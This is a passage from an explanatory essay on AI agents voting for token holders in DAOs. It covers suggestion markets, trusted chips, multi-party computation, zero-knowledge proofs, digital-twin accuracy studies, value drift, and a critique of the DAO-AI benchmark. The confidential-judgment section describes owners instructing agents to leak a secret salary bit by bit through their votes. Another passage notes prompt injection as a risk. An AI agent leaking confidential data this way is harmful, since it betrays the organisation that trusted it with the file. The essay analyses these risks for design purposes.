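Agents would also make it easy to flood a DAO with proposals. To address this, Buterin proposed a "suggestion market", in which AI agents bet on which submissions the DAO will accept. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity* explains that anyone could submit a proposal or an argument, and each submission would have its own token. Holders of that token would receive a payout if the DAO accepted the submission.

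Suppose a DAO receives 500 proposals in a month, and each has a token that pays $1 if the proposal passes and nothing otherwise. Most are junk, and their tokens trade at a cent. One agent reads a neglected proposal whose token trades at 10 cents, estimates that the proposal has an even chance of passing, and buys 100 tokens for $10. The tokens will pay $100 if it passes, so the agent expects to gain $40. Its purchase raises the price and moves the proposal up the list. Members then read the twenty proposals with the highest prices, so the DAO doesn't need a screening committee like House of Stake's.

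The price predicts acceptance rather than quality, though, so a bad idea can be a good bet if it is popular. A delegate with enough votes to pass a proposal alone could also decide their own bet by buying the proposal's token at 10 cents and then voting yes. A proposer could buy his own proposal's tokens to get it onto the list, which might cost less than advertising. Members would therefore have to trust that large voters stay out of the market, or that somebody would catch them. They would also have to trust whoever records which submissions the DAO accepted.

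The market also needs money to pay the winners. In a report on Buterin's views of prediction markets in general, MEXC lists three groups that can supply it: naive traders who lose money, buyers of information who subsidize the market, and people who bet to offset a risk they already carry. Buterin thought the third group was the most sustainable source. But hardly anyone needs to offset the risk that a DAO will accept a forum comment, so the DAO itself would have to pay for the information. Buterin noted that such subsidies have a public goods problem, since everybody benefits regardless of who pays. A DAO can avoid this by paying from its common treasury.

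A poorly designed subsidy could reward people for submitting junk proposals. In Robin Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule, a standard type of automated market, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln(1/s), where b sets the size of the market and s is the opening probability of the outcome that occurs. If b is $100 and every proposal opens at a 50 percent chance of acceptance, somebody could submit junk, bet against it and collect up to $69 each time. Opening at 1 percent cuts that to about $1. The sponsor could then lose up to $461 on a proposal that the DAO accepts, but that money would reward people for finding something useful.

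### Agents that judge secret information

A DAO cannot easily put a legal dispute or an employee's pay to a vote, because thousands of voters would have to see confidential information. Organizations usually appoint a few people to handle such matters and give them a lot of power. Buterin suggested having members' personal AI agents judge these matters instead. "You submit your personal LLM into a black box," he wrote, and the model reads the private information and outputs only its judgment. This hides the information from the model's owner and the model's contents from everyone else.

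The box could be a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip. The chip signs a statement identifying the program running inside it. The owner's software checks this statement and sends the agent in encrypted form, and the DAO sends the secret file the same way. The chip decrypts both, runs the agent, and releases a yes or a no.

Users then depend on the chip and its maker. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that they must trust the maker to have built what it promised and not to have kept a copy of the private key. Anyone with that key could falsely certify that an unsealed machine is sealed and read everything sent to it. The hardware may also be vulnerable even if the cryptography is sound. Buterin seems to accept these risks. According to FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), he suggested in an October 2026 speech that the old cryptocurrency saying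 "not your keys, not your coins" might become "not your silicon, not your keys".

Multi-party computation avoids relying on one chip by splitting the data among several computers. Suppose three agents vote 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means yes. Each agent splits its vote into three numbers that add up to the vote, then sends one number to each of three computers.

| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Sum |
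|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 5 | −7 | 3 | 1 |
| Second agent | −2 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Third agent | 8 | 1 | −8 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 0 | −9 | 2 |

The computers publish only their totals, which add up to two yes votes, and no computer has seen a vote. Real systems choose the numbers at random from a fixed range and let sums wrap around, so that a single share reveals nothing about the vote. The voters must trust that the three computers' operators do not all work together, since their combined records would reveal every vote. This basic version also assumes that no computer reports a false total.

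Adding votes this way takes far less computation than running a language model. Blockworks' *It's Vitalik's birthday today*, from January 2024, reports Buterin's estimate that cryptographic methods could multiply the computing cost of parts of an AI model by 200. At that rate, a judgment that normally costs two cents would cost $4, or $40,000 for ten thousand members. The methods may have improved since, but the added cost helps explain why designs like this one rely on trusted chips. Buterin also called for more use of garbled circuits, a technique that lets two parties compute a result from encrypted inputs without trusting the hardware.

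Neither method stops an agent from leaking the secret through its vote, which Buterin said is the only thing the agent would reveal. Suppose the file contains a salary below $1,048,576 (2^20). Someone who controls 20 agents could instruct each to report a different binary digit of the salary, voting yes for 1 and no for 0. If the DAO published the individual votes, that person could work out the salary to the dollar. Publishing only the total would make this much harder. So would accepting only agents whose instructions the DAO had checked, though owners might not want their private agents inspected.

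Members must also trust whoever assembles the file. If a manager leaves out half the evidence in a dispute, every agent will judge the dispute on the remaining half, and no outsider will be able to tell. Cybergov published its models' inputs so that people could look for this kind of omission.

### Proving a right to vote without giving a name

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes it as a way to prove that something has a certain property, rather than just promise it, without disclosing more. In Buterin's design, an agent would prove that its owner is eligible to vote without revealing which wallet belongs to the owner.

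The DAO could begin with a list of eligible voters, each of whom holds a secret number linked to their entry. To vote, the agent would prove that it knows the secret for one of the entries, without revealing which one. It would also submit a tag computed from the secret and the proposal. If the same person voted twice on a proposal, both votes would have the same tag, so the system would reject the second. The person's tag would be different for each proposal, so nobody could link their votes across proposals.

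Voters have to trust that the list is right and that the software has no errors. Some proof systems also start with a setup that generates secret values, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) notes that a change to the rules being proved requires a new setup and deployment. It therefore recommends these proofs for fixed tasks, such as checking eligibility and counting votes, and other methods for rules that keep changing.

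Token voting makes anonymity harder. If the running total jumps by 2.45 million, everybody can tell from the size of the jump which delegate has voted. The system would have to hide the running total and publish only the final result, with a proof that it had counted correctly. Even that fails if the vote is unanimous, because the result reveals how everyone voted.

Rodrigues explains that anonymity is meant to guard against coercion, bribery and the copying of large holders' votes. It would prevent copying if nobody could see the votes early. It makes bribery harder because a buyer can't look up how someone voted, although secret bribery contracts might get around this.

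Secrecy would also make voting agents harder to monitor. Delegates could count Event Horizon's voters and read Cybergov's reasons because both were public. If votes were secret, an owner could still check her own agent, but outsiders could not tell whether thousands of agents had begun to vote alike after a software update.

### The case for private human votes

*Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, agrees with Buterin about the problem but rejects his solution. It instead presents BeTrueCore, a planned system in which people vote in secret and AI agents can only read. The post argues that Buterin's agent interprets a person's values, while someone voting in secret can express them directly. If people stay silent or follow the crowd because they fear disapproval, a secret ballot addresses the cause, whereas an agent trained on their public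 statements would copy views they only pretended to hold.

That last point is a serious problem for Buterin's proposal, because the agents would learn partly from their owners' writing. Private conversations and direct instructions would help only if owners were franker in them than in their writing.

BeTrueCore's own design is harder to defend. The project got the idea partly from claims that random-number generators behaved oddly during events such as the September 11 attacks, and it acknowledges that the interpretation is contested. The design would weight votes by the "quality of ethical judgments" rather than by tokens, which would give great power to whoever defines quality. The project promises that nobody can observe the votes, but it relies on MACI, an anti-bribery voting system that in its usual form has a coordinator who can read them.

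Buterin would reply that secrecy doesn't give people more time. Under BeTrueCore, each participant makes seven decisions a day, with one or two hours allotted for all of them. A token holder who won't spend half an hour on one proposal is unlikely to accept that, even if the vote is secret. The argument for secret human voting is strongest when people have few decisions to make and already have opinions about them.

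The two ideas can also work together. An agent could handle routine proposals and pass the important ones to its owner, who would vote by secret ballot. The post presents BeTrueCore as an additional layer for moments when a group needs a direct human answer. This would still depend on the agent recognizing those moments.

### What people have built

Nobody appears to have built the full design. The projects that Xia and colleagues reviewed in May 2026 each cover a piece of it. One of them, DAO-Agent, uses language models to plan tasks off the blockchain and zero-knowledge proofs to check each agent's contribution, which cut the cost of verification by up to 99.9 percent. It does not address whether an agent votes as its owner would.

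*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that agents on the UOMI Network vote for individual token holders according to rules set in advance on the blockchain. Fixed rules are easier to check than preferences inferred from someone's messages, but can't cover a question nobody foresaw. Event Horizon's agents came closer to what Buterin described, but lacked the privacy he proposed. *Slaying the Dragon* mentions Ailve DAO, which went in the direction he warned against, with one AI that manages all proposals, can control the results and pays out funds automatically.

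BeTrueCore did not have even a minimal working version at the time of its post. In his October speech, Buterin expected AI and blockchain applications to merge further over the next two years. FintecDaily reports that he listed three problems with letting agents act on a blockchain: hidden instructions in what they read, misunderstandings of what the user wants, and doubts about whether the AI itself can be trusted. Trusted chips and zero-knowledge proofs can keep an agent's vote private and prove that it counts, but they solve none of these problems, so the vote may still be wrong.

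## Can a model vote as its owner would, and keep doing so?

Buterin's plan works only if an agent can predict how its owner would vote. The same is true of the plan in *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025), which would give every citizen an AI delegate and assumes that developers will first fix the models' errors and biases. Since 2024, researchers have tested models by having them predict real people's votes and survey answers. The best models do clearly better than guessing but are still often wrong, and the effect on a vote depends mostly on whether their errors cancel out.

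An agent's accuracy can mean three things. Suppose the holder with 200 tokens says today that she opposes a $500,000 grant for a security tool. An agent can be accurate by predicting that answer, which is all that most experiments measure. Two weeks later she might answer differently, and an agent that votes for her then should match the later answer. An agent could also aim for the vote she would cast after learning more. For example, she might support the grant if she read the proposal and learned that the tool would have caught last year's bug.

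### Language models as voters in 2024

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 vote in place of 180 university students in Zurich who had chosen among 24 city projects in an earlier experiment. They measured overlap as the number of projects that both student and model picked, divided by the number that either picked. The overlap averaged 0.18 when the model had no information about the student and 0.30 when it had a description of the student's interests and district, compared with about 0.13 for two random picks of five projects. At 0.30, student and model share roughly two of their five projects. The descriptions also made the agents more self-interested than the students, who gave more votes to projects outside their own district and favorite category.

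Models predict people's votes more accurately on simple ballots. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, simulated more than 50,000 voters and matched 84.5 percent of individual choices in two-way US elections. In a real vote on the budget of the Swiss town of Aarau, with many projects on the ballot, the match was 5.7 percent. Most DAO votes are also two-way, but party loyalty makes US elections easy to predict, and a request for 50,000 DOT has no party affiliation. One result from Aarau does favor agents in DAOs. Agents that stood in for residents likely to abstain out of low engagement restored up to 50 percent more of the result lost through abstention than agents for randomly chosen voters did. The vote was counted under a rule, rarely used in DAOs, that spreads the budget across groups of voters.

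Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes a 2024 study with Grandi and Hidalgo that used 8,719 choices 267 volunteers made between pairs of policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign. The volunteers also gave their age, education and political orientation. The researchers trained six models on data from half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half. The best model predicted 76.7 percent of the choices, where a coin toss would get 50 percent. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also beat a rule that assumes people always choose policies from their own side's candidate. But the models were given only demographic facts about the people in the test, so they were predicting what such people tend to choose. The models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a degree.

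### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that has detailed information about one real person and answers as that person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest interview-based test. The researchers revised the paper in November 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants then filled in surveys. The model had to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The researchers removed those questions from the information the model could read about each participant.

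| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Both, with a model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

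Rich information helps, but a short self-description was hardly better than assigning everyone the most common answer. Event Horizon's two-minute questionnaire may be closer to the self-description than to the interview, although questions about governance would be more relevant than a general life story. A much shorter interview might be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when the researchers deleted 80 percent of each transcript.

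The same study gives organizations that vote on money a reason for caution. Participants also played five economic games with real payments, deciding how much to share or to entrust to a stranger. Interviews and surveys did not improve the model's predictions of individual choices, which were no closer than the group's average. Models trained on other participants' choices were slightly closer, but they predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

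Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the twins and the people. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to its human's, so answering 6 when the human answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographics scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

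The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. The correlation between their answers and the humans' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone (1 would be a perfect match in who scored higher and lower). The twins' correlation was lower on political questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same gap in personality tests, where a model can have a low average error just by staying close to what most people answer. An agent like that would often agree with its owner but would add little to what a poll of all holders could show.

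The two studies asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a familiar survey, partly from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues used many new questions, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and switching to newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not help much. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports similar results from a polling company's experiments. Simulated respondents came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The company sells surveys of humans, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is consistent with the other two studies. A DAO proposal is nearly always a new question, so the less favorable results are probably the better guide.

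### The same person on another day

The first version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for an accuracy of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant 85 percent of the participants' own consistency over two weeks, not 85 percent of answers matching. By that standard, the newest figure is about 92 percent (72.8 divided by 79.5). A company could truthfully advertise such an agent as 92 percent as consistent as its owner, even though it would answer more than one question in four differently from its owner.

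The adjustment is fair for judging the model, because nobody can predict an answer that the owner changes from one week to the next. But a DAO counts votes as the agents cast them. An owner who wavers on a question may accept either vote, but if she has held the same view for years and the agent votes against it, the adjusted figure hides a real error.

Two weeks is also a short test for agents that Event Horizon said would vote "in perpetuity". Of 131 questions that other researchers had tracked in panels surveyed two years apart, 108 had more consistent answers in the two-week test. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) has a more suitable design. It gives a model the answers that 6,276 members of a Dutch survey panel gave before 2023 and has it predict the same people's answers from 2023 on.

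An agent should also change its position about as often as its owner does. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that people switched sides on a question in 8.1 percent of cases within ten days. Standard simulated people built on the base model Qwen switched in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases between two runs, although nothing about them had changed. Most types of simulated people built on Gemma switched less often than humans. A DAO could therefore mistake random variation in a model for a change of opinion among its members, or miss a real change because the agents are too rigid.

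### What the owner would choose after learning more

Most token holders have no opinion on a proposal they have not read, so an agent may have no stated answer to match. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests that agents could predict how an investor would vote if they had studied the issue thoroughly. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) considers representatives that act in people's best interests even when this conflicts with what those people say they want.

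Having an agent vote as its owner would if she were informed is the most attractive goal and the hardest to check. If an agent votes for a grant its owner said she opposed, its operator can always reply that she would have agreed had she read the proposal. The only direct test is to inform some owners and see what they choose.

In 2017 South Korea surveyed a panel of citizens on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, before they received information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents per model from survey records matched to the panel, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to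 the real panel than having each agent reason alone.

Models know more than most voters, and the twins in Peng and colleagues' studies tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they modeled did not. But the Korean result suggests that giving a model of a person more knowledge does not produce the opinion the person would form with the same knowledge. Owners may not want their agents to vote on that better-informed opinion anyway. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks participants whether their agent should defend their opinions or adapt them as new information comes up, and any DAO could sensibly ask owners the same question before their agents start voting.

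### Ten thousand agents or ten people?

Event Horizon preferred 10,000 agents that match their owners 90 percent of the time to 10 people voting by hand. Suppose 5,200 of the 10,000 owners support a proposal, and each agent independently has a 10 percent chance of voting against its owner's view. On average, the supporters' agents cast 4,680 votes in favor and the opponents' agents add 480 by mistake, for a total of 5,160. The proposal still passes, with 51.6 percent of the vote instead of 52 percent. Chance typically moves the total by about 30 votes, far too few to erase a lead of 160 over the halfway mark.

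Now suppose that only 4,500 owners support the proposal and all 1,000 errors are made by opponents' agents, perhaps because the model is biased toward ambitious technical projects. The agents are still 90 percent accurate, but they cast 5,500 votes in favor, and the proposal passes with 55 percent of the vote even though 55 percent of owners oppose it.

| True support | Direction of the errors | Support among agents |
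|---|---|---|
| 52% | Independent and symmetric | 51.6% |
| 45% | Independent and symmetric | 46% |
| 45% | Three quarters toward yes | 50% |
| 45% | All toward yes | 55% |

Adding agents reduces their random errors but not their shared lean toward yes. Ten randomly chosen humans have no such lean, but their random errors are large. If a DAO picked ten owners at random when true support was 52 percent, a majority would favor the proposal only 43 percent of the time. They would tie 24 percent of the time and oppose it 33 percent of the time. At 45 percent support, ten random owners would reach the right result half the time, whereas the agents whose errors all lean toward yes would get it wrong every time.

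Part of the twins' error in the experiments was a shared bias. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed significantly from the humans' on 105 of 164 outcomes. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, for example, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. Their averages were off by 0.352 standard deviations, which the researchers calculate is about as inaccurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. The studies used hundreds of twins each on average, and adding thousands more would not have helped, because the bias would have remained.

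Park and colleagues found less of it. Their best simulations without special training were off by 0.16 standard deviations, which by the same calculation is about as accurate as asking 40 people, and they had almost no partisan lean. But the polling company missed by 12.8 points, more than the ten-point shift in the example. None of these studies involved DAO proposals, so nobody knows which way agents would lean on a treasury grant.

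Event Horizon also never had 10,000 agents. With 160 agents and owners split 83 to 77, agents with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors would produce the same majority as their owners only about 70 percent of the time, and the pool would then cast all its votes for whichever side won. Many of its ten human voters were already active delegates, so they were not a random sample. The claim is right for a large group of agents whose errors cancel out, but it is impossible to tell from average accuracy, even when measured, whether they do.

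### How an agent drifts from its owner

An agent that starts out voting as its owner would can become less accurate over time, which is called value drift. Unlike Arbitrum's mandate drift, value drift can happen without anyone changing the agent's purpose. One cause is that owners change their minds while their agents keep voting on the old instructions.

Old data make this worse. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) used descriptions built from one survey to predict answers to later ones. Descriptions based on behavior in 2014 scored 0.676 for matching the distribution of answers in 2023, below a baseline of 0.780 (1 is a perfect match). Descriptions from 2019 still worked well. Attitudes stayed useful for longer than behavior but predicted individuals less well. Adding new information may not fully fix the problem, because *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests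 how well AI assistants track users' changing preferences, links the models' errors to a tendency to favor earlier evidence over newer.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people taught one agent through their past choices and another through written instructions. For about three quarters of them, the choices worked at least as well as the instructions. An owner might therefore do best to train her agent on her past votes. But if votes go out of date as privacy habits do, she would have to replace them more often than a statement of her principles.

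Operators can also change an agent's prompt or what it reads. Event Horizon did this when it added forum discussions after people had set up their agents. No experiment appears to have measured how such a change affects agents that are voting for real owners. Laboratory results are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the order of the projects changed the collective ranking of agents built on LLaMA-2, even though each agent gave a convincing reason for its vote. Park and colleagues tried several prompts on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy, but equally accurate prompts can still produce different votes if the errors fall on different people.

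The same problem arises when an operator replaces the base model. Park and colleagues ran their whole study with both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, and the newer model matched participants' survey answers more often, by 4.1 percentage points on average. It also made people look more alike, as its interview-based answers had 84 percent of the participants' spread, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4o. If an upgrade raises an agent's accuracy on yes-or-no votes from 68 to 72 percent, between 4 and 60 out of 100 votes could change, and up to 28 could go from right to wrong. An owner might be worse off after the upgrade if those new errors fall on the issues she cares about.

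Finally, owners may come to adopt their agents' views. If a holder reads her agent's rationale before every vote and gradually accepts it, the two will agree more often, even though the agent has learned nothing about her. Nobody appears to have followed the owners of voting agents to see whether this happens. In the closest work, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped write agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. The paper warns that taking part in the design may lead people to trust the agent too much.

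### Checking for drift

The simplest remedy is to question owners again regularly. Some answers will change for no lasting reason, so an operator needs to know how many to expect. If people switch sides on 8.1 percent of questions within ten days, an owner who answers 25 questions a second time will switch on about two. Six or more switches would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so that many would be a good reason to rebuild the agent.

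Asking owners whether they are satisfied is less useful. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, people who chose the agent with written instructions wrongly believed, on average, that it represented them better than the other agent. Event Horizon plans to check accuracy by asking owners after votes, which has the same weakness. Owners who have already seen the agent's vote may also be inclined to defend it.

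A better method is to have a random sample of owners vote themselves before they see what their agents chose. Suppose 200 owners do this, and 20 of their agents got the vote wrong. If about half of the errors went each way, the total is probably close to right. If all 20 turned a no into a yes, the agents lean toward yes, since errors equally likely in either direction would all fall on one side only about once in 500,000 times. A sample of this size would reliably reveal a ten-point lean but could easily miss a two-point one, so it helps least in close votes. The DAO could also pay half of the sample to study the proposal first, which would show how far the agents are from their owners' informed views.

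As well as using a small sample of real votes to check the agents, a DAO could combine it with many predicted votes. This might produce a more accurate result, but it would give up the idea that each agent represents one person. In the Brazilian study, the choices of 5 percent of the volunteers explained about 30 percent of the variation in the whole group's support for different policies. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 percent.

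Delegations that expire would stop agents from voting on behalf of owners who have lost interest or forgotten about them, but they would also lower turnout, which matters in DAOs that struggle to reach a quorum. Expiry would not catch a model that changes the day after an owner renews, and an owner could renew with one click without checking how the agent votes. Asking her to vote on three recent proposals before renewing would take longer, but it would produce evidence of whether the agent still votes as she would. In *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, Droll, Kaushik and Messias propose software that watches how delegates vote and alerts the people who delegated to them when the votes touch on their values. They designed it for delegates in general and planned a field study with a prototype, so its benefits are still unproven.

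When a base model changes, an operator can give old proposals to both the old and the new model and compare the votes. At two cents per reading, replaying 50 proposals for 160 agents would cost $160 per model. The operator should first run the old model twice to see how many votes change without a new model. In Park and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave the same answer on only 79 percent of questions when they repeated the run. The operator could then show each owner the votes that differ between the two models and ask which she prefers.

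The new model may also have read about old proposals in training. Peng and colleagues saw a version of this problem with the default effect, people's tendency to keep the option already selected. Their twins showed the effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one. A model that remembers how a DAO voted could likewise do well in a replay and badly on the next proposal, so the replay should include some proposals the model cannot have seen.

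## The DAO-AI study: an AI voter tested on past proposals

The digital-twin experiments compared each agent with one person, but an AI delegate votes for many holders, so researchers compare its votes with the DAO's decisions. Xia and colleagues called *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) the most systematic test of this kind. Its agent picked the winning option on 92.5 percent of past proposals from eight DAOs. But a program that approves every proposal might score about as well, and the agent had data on how people were voting.

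### From a link to a vote

Capponi and colleagues at Columbia University and IBM collected 3,383 proposals from Snapshot. About half came from Balancer (890) and Aura Finance (825), and the rest came from Aave (729), Arbitrum (349), Metis (208), Lido (197), Uniswap (107) and 1inch (78). Proposals to adjust settings for liquidity and supported assets are the largest category, at 23 percent. Funding requests make up 14 percent.

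Given the Snapshot link to a proposal, such as one for Aave to accept a new token as collateral for loans, the system gathers information with four tools. The first downloads the proposal's text, options, dates and individual votes. The second reads the forum thread and rates how favorable the comments are. The third works out how the vote developed, including which option led in each quarter of the voting period and whether the totals jumped suddenly. The fourth collects market data from the three days before and after the vote.

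All of this goes into a prompt for GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model's instructions are to choose the option that will maximize the organization's long-term growth, treat the running tally as only one piece of evidence, and learn from similar past proposals. The model returns one option and a written justification.

### The scores

Capponi and colleagues scored each of the agent's choices on whether it matched the outcome, what share of the voting power agreed with it (token agreement), and what share of the voters did (headcount agreement). Suppose two large holders vote yes with 700,000 tokens and eight small holders vote no with 300,000, so the proposal passes. If the agent votes no, its choice doesn't match the outcome, and it scores 0.3 for token agreement and 0.8 for headcount agreement.

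| Average score | Agent sees only what existed before voting | Agent also sees the vote and later discussion | Close votes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the winning option | 91.7% | 92.5% | 54.2% |
| Share of voting power on the agent's side | 89.4% | 91.2% | 45.3% |
| Share of voters on the agent's side | 90.0% | 90.8% | 66.8% |

Most of the votes were lopsided. In the median vote, the winning option took 99 percent of the voting power. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) had found the same pattern in three of these DAOs. In that study, 76 percent of Aave's proposals, 67 percent of Uniswap's and 61 percent of Balancer's received at least 99 percent of votes in favor.

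The agent also appeared to do much better than people. Among people who had voted on at least five proposals, the average voter backed the winning side 76.6 percent of the time. But differences in participation can distort this comparison, because people choose which proposals to vote on, while the agent voted on all of them. Suppose nine routine proposals each pass unanimously with ten voters, and a tenth passes 600 to 400. If each person votes only once, the average voter backs the winning side 63 percent of the time, while a program that always votes yes does so every time. The five-vote minimum probably reduces this distortion without removing it. The gap nearly disappears on a token-weighted average, which is 91.2 percent for the agent and 90.8 percent for humans.

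### What a program that always votes yes would score

If 93 of 100 proposals pass, a program that approves everything matches the outcome 93 percent of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. Let a be the observed agreement, and e the agreement to expect if the program and the DAO each kept their own proportions of yes and no but paired them at random. Then

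kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e).

For the program that always votes yes, e is also 0.93, so kappa is zero. Another program might oppose four of the seven failed proposals and wrongly oppose four that passed. It would also match 93 outcomes and get the same raw score, but its e would be about 0.861 and its kappa about 0.50.

Capponi and colleagues don't report how many of the proposals they tested had passed, but approval is the norm elsewhere. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, counted 40,070 wins for approval and 5,376 for rejection in Snapshot votes from 2020 to 2023, or 88 percent approval. Lo Monaco, Momtaz and Vismara, in *Distributed governance and value creation in decentralized autonomous organizations*, found that 87.2 percent of 26,363 proposals passed on two other platforms. In Arbitrum, 17 of 19 onchain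 proposals passed in 2025, according to Tally. DefiLlama's *Aave*, a list of that DAO's votes, shows 20 approvals and 3 rejections in March and early April 2025. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports an average approval rate of 96.8 percent for DAOs on the Internet Computer. A program that always votes yes would score between about 87 and 97 percent in these settings, a range that includes the agent's 92.5 percent.

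Most US shareholder proposals, by contrast, fail. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* reports 13 approvals among 334 proposals in the 2025–2026 season, so a program that always voted no would have matched the outcome 96 percent of the time.

One table in *DAO-AI* may contain the missing pass rate. It splits the proposals by whether "change" is yes or no.

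| Proposals | Number | Humans agreed with the outcome | Agent agreed with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no vote, change = yes | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Yes-or-no vote, change = no | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, change = yes | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, change = no | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

According to a note under the table, the label describes what the proposal asks for. But the table's title refers to the type of decision, and the same split appears as "decision direction" in a related table, so the label may instead record the result. If it does, 86 percent of proposals passed and the agent beat the always-yes program by about six points. Its kappa on yes-or-no votes would be about 0.72, assuming it never abstained. That is much better than chance, although the agent would have supported more than a third of the proposals voters rejected. If the note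 is right, the published figures give neither a kappa nor a score on rejected proposals.

### Close votes

The agent picked the winner in 54.2 percent of the 156 votes where the winning option received no more than 60 percent of the voting power. Among these were 118 yes-or-no votes, and it was right on 58.1 percent of them. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

These close votes also raise a doubt about how the study recorded outcomes. On average, the agent's choice had 45.3 percent of the voting power, but the recorded winner had only 37.4 percent. That would be impossible if the winner always had the most voting power. One possible explanation is that some DAOs require more than a lead for a proposal to pass. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) explains that Uniswap's first Snapshot vote needs at least 25,000 votes in favor, so a proposal that leads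 by 20,000 to 1,000 still fails. Unusual ballot types or data errors could also explain the gap. Some of the agent's apparent mistakes may therefore be votes for the option with the most voting power.

### What the agent could have known

An agent that can see which option led in the last quarter of a vote can usually tell which one won. Some of the study's measures of sudden jumps also use the eventual winner's total. A delegate voting before the deadline could not have this information. According to a proposal that Event Horizon copied for its pool, Arbitrum's Snapshot votes stay private until voting ends, so a delegate there could not see any tally.

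An agent can also learn things from early votes that are not in the proposal. Han, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Blockholders Vote*, examine when large holders vote early to lead others and when they wait to learn from them. If informed holders vote first, an agent that follows the tally relies on their judgment.

Capponi and colleagues partly addressed this by running the agent a second time with only the proposal, the proposer's reputation and similar past cases. Its score fell by less than a point, to 91.7 percent, and it chose differently on only 134 proposals. This is their best evidence that the agent wasn't just copying the tally. But most votes were so one-sided that an agent inclined to vote yes would have got nearly the same result in both runs. They do not give a separate score for the second run on close votes, where the tally would have helped most. The winning option's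 average share of voting power was 94.1 percent in one run and 97.4 percent in the other. The agent's choices cannot affect that share, so the runs may have covered different proposals.

Even with the tally removed, GPT-4o mini may have learned the results of some votes in training. OpenAI says the model's training data ends in October 2023. By November 2023, Snapshot held 105 Uniswap proposals, 156 from Lido, 457 from Aave and 625 from Balancer, by Balietti and colleagues' count. The total equals about 70 percent of the number of proposals that *DAO-AI* takes from these four DAOs, and the Uniswap count nearly matches its number of Uniswap proposals. A small model probably doesn't remember the result of a routine vote, but Capponi and colleagues did not compare its accuracy on proposals from before and after the training cutoff.

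The search for similar proposals could also leak the outcome. If it returns proposals made after the one being tested, a request to fund a project's second phase, for example, would reveal that the proposal for the first phase had passed. The prompt includes an instruction to use only forum comments posted before the vote closed, but these can include comments about how the vote is going.

### Did the market agree?

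Capponi and colleagues also checked whether token prices and users' deposits rose after the decisions the agent endorsed. They put the chance of a price rise at 46 to 52 percent for the agent's choices and 46 to 48 percent for the DAOs' decisions. These figures exclude the agent's worst group, the 71 multi-option proposals labeled "change = no", where the chance was 32 percent. They concluded that the agent's voting was "economically valid rather than random or purely mimetic".

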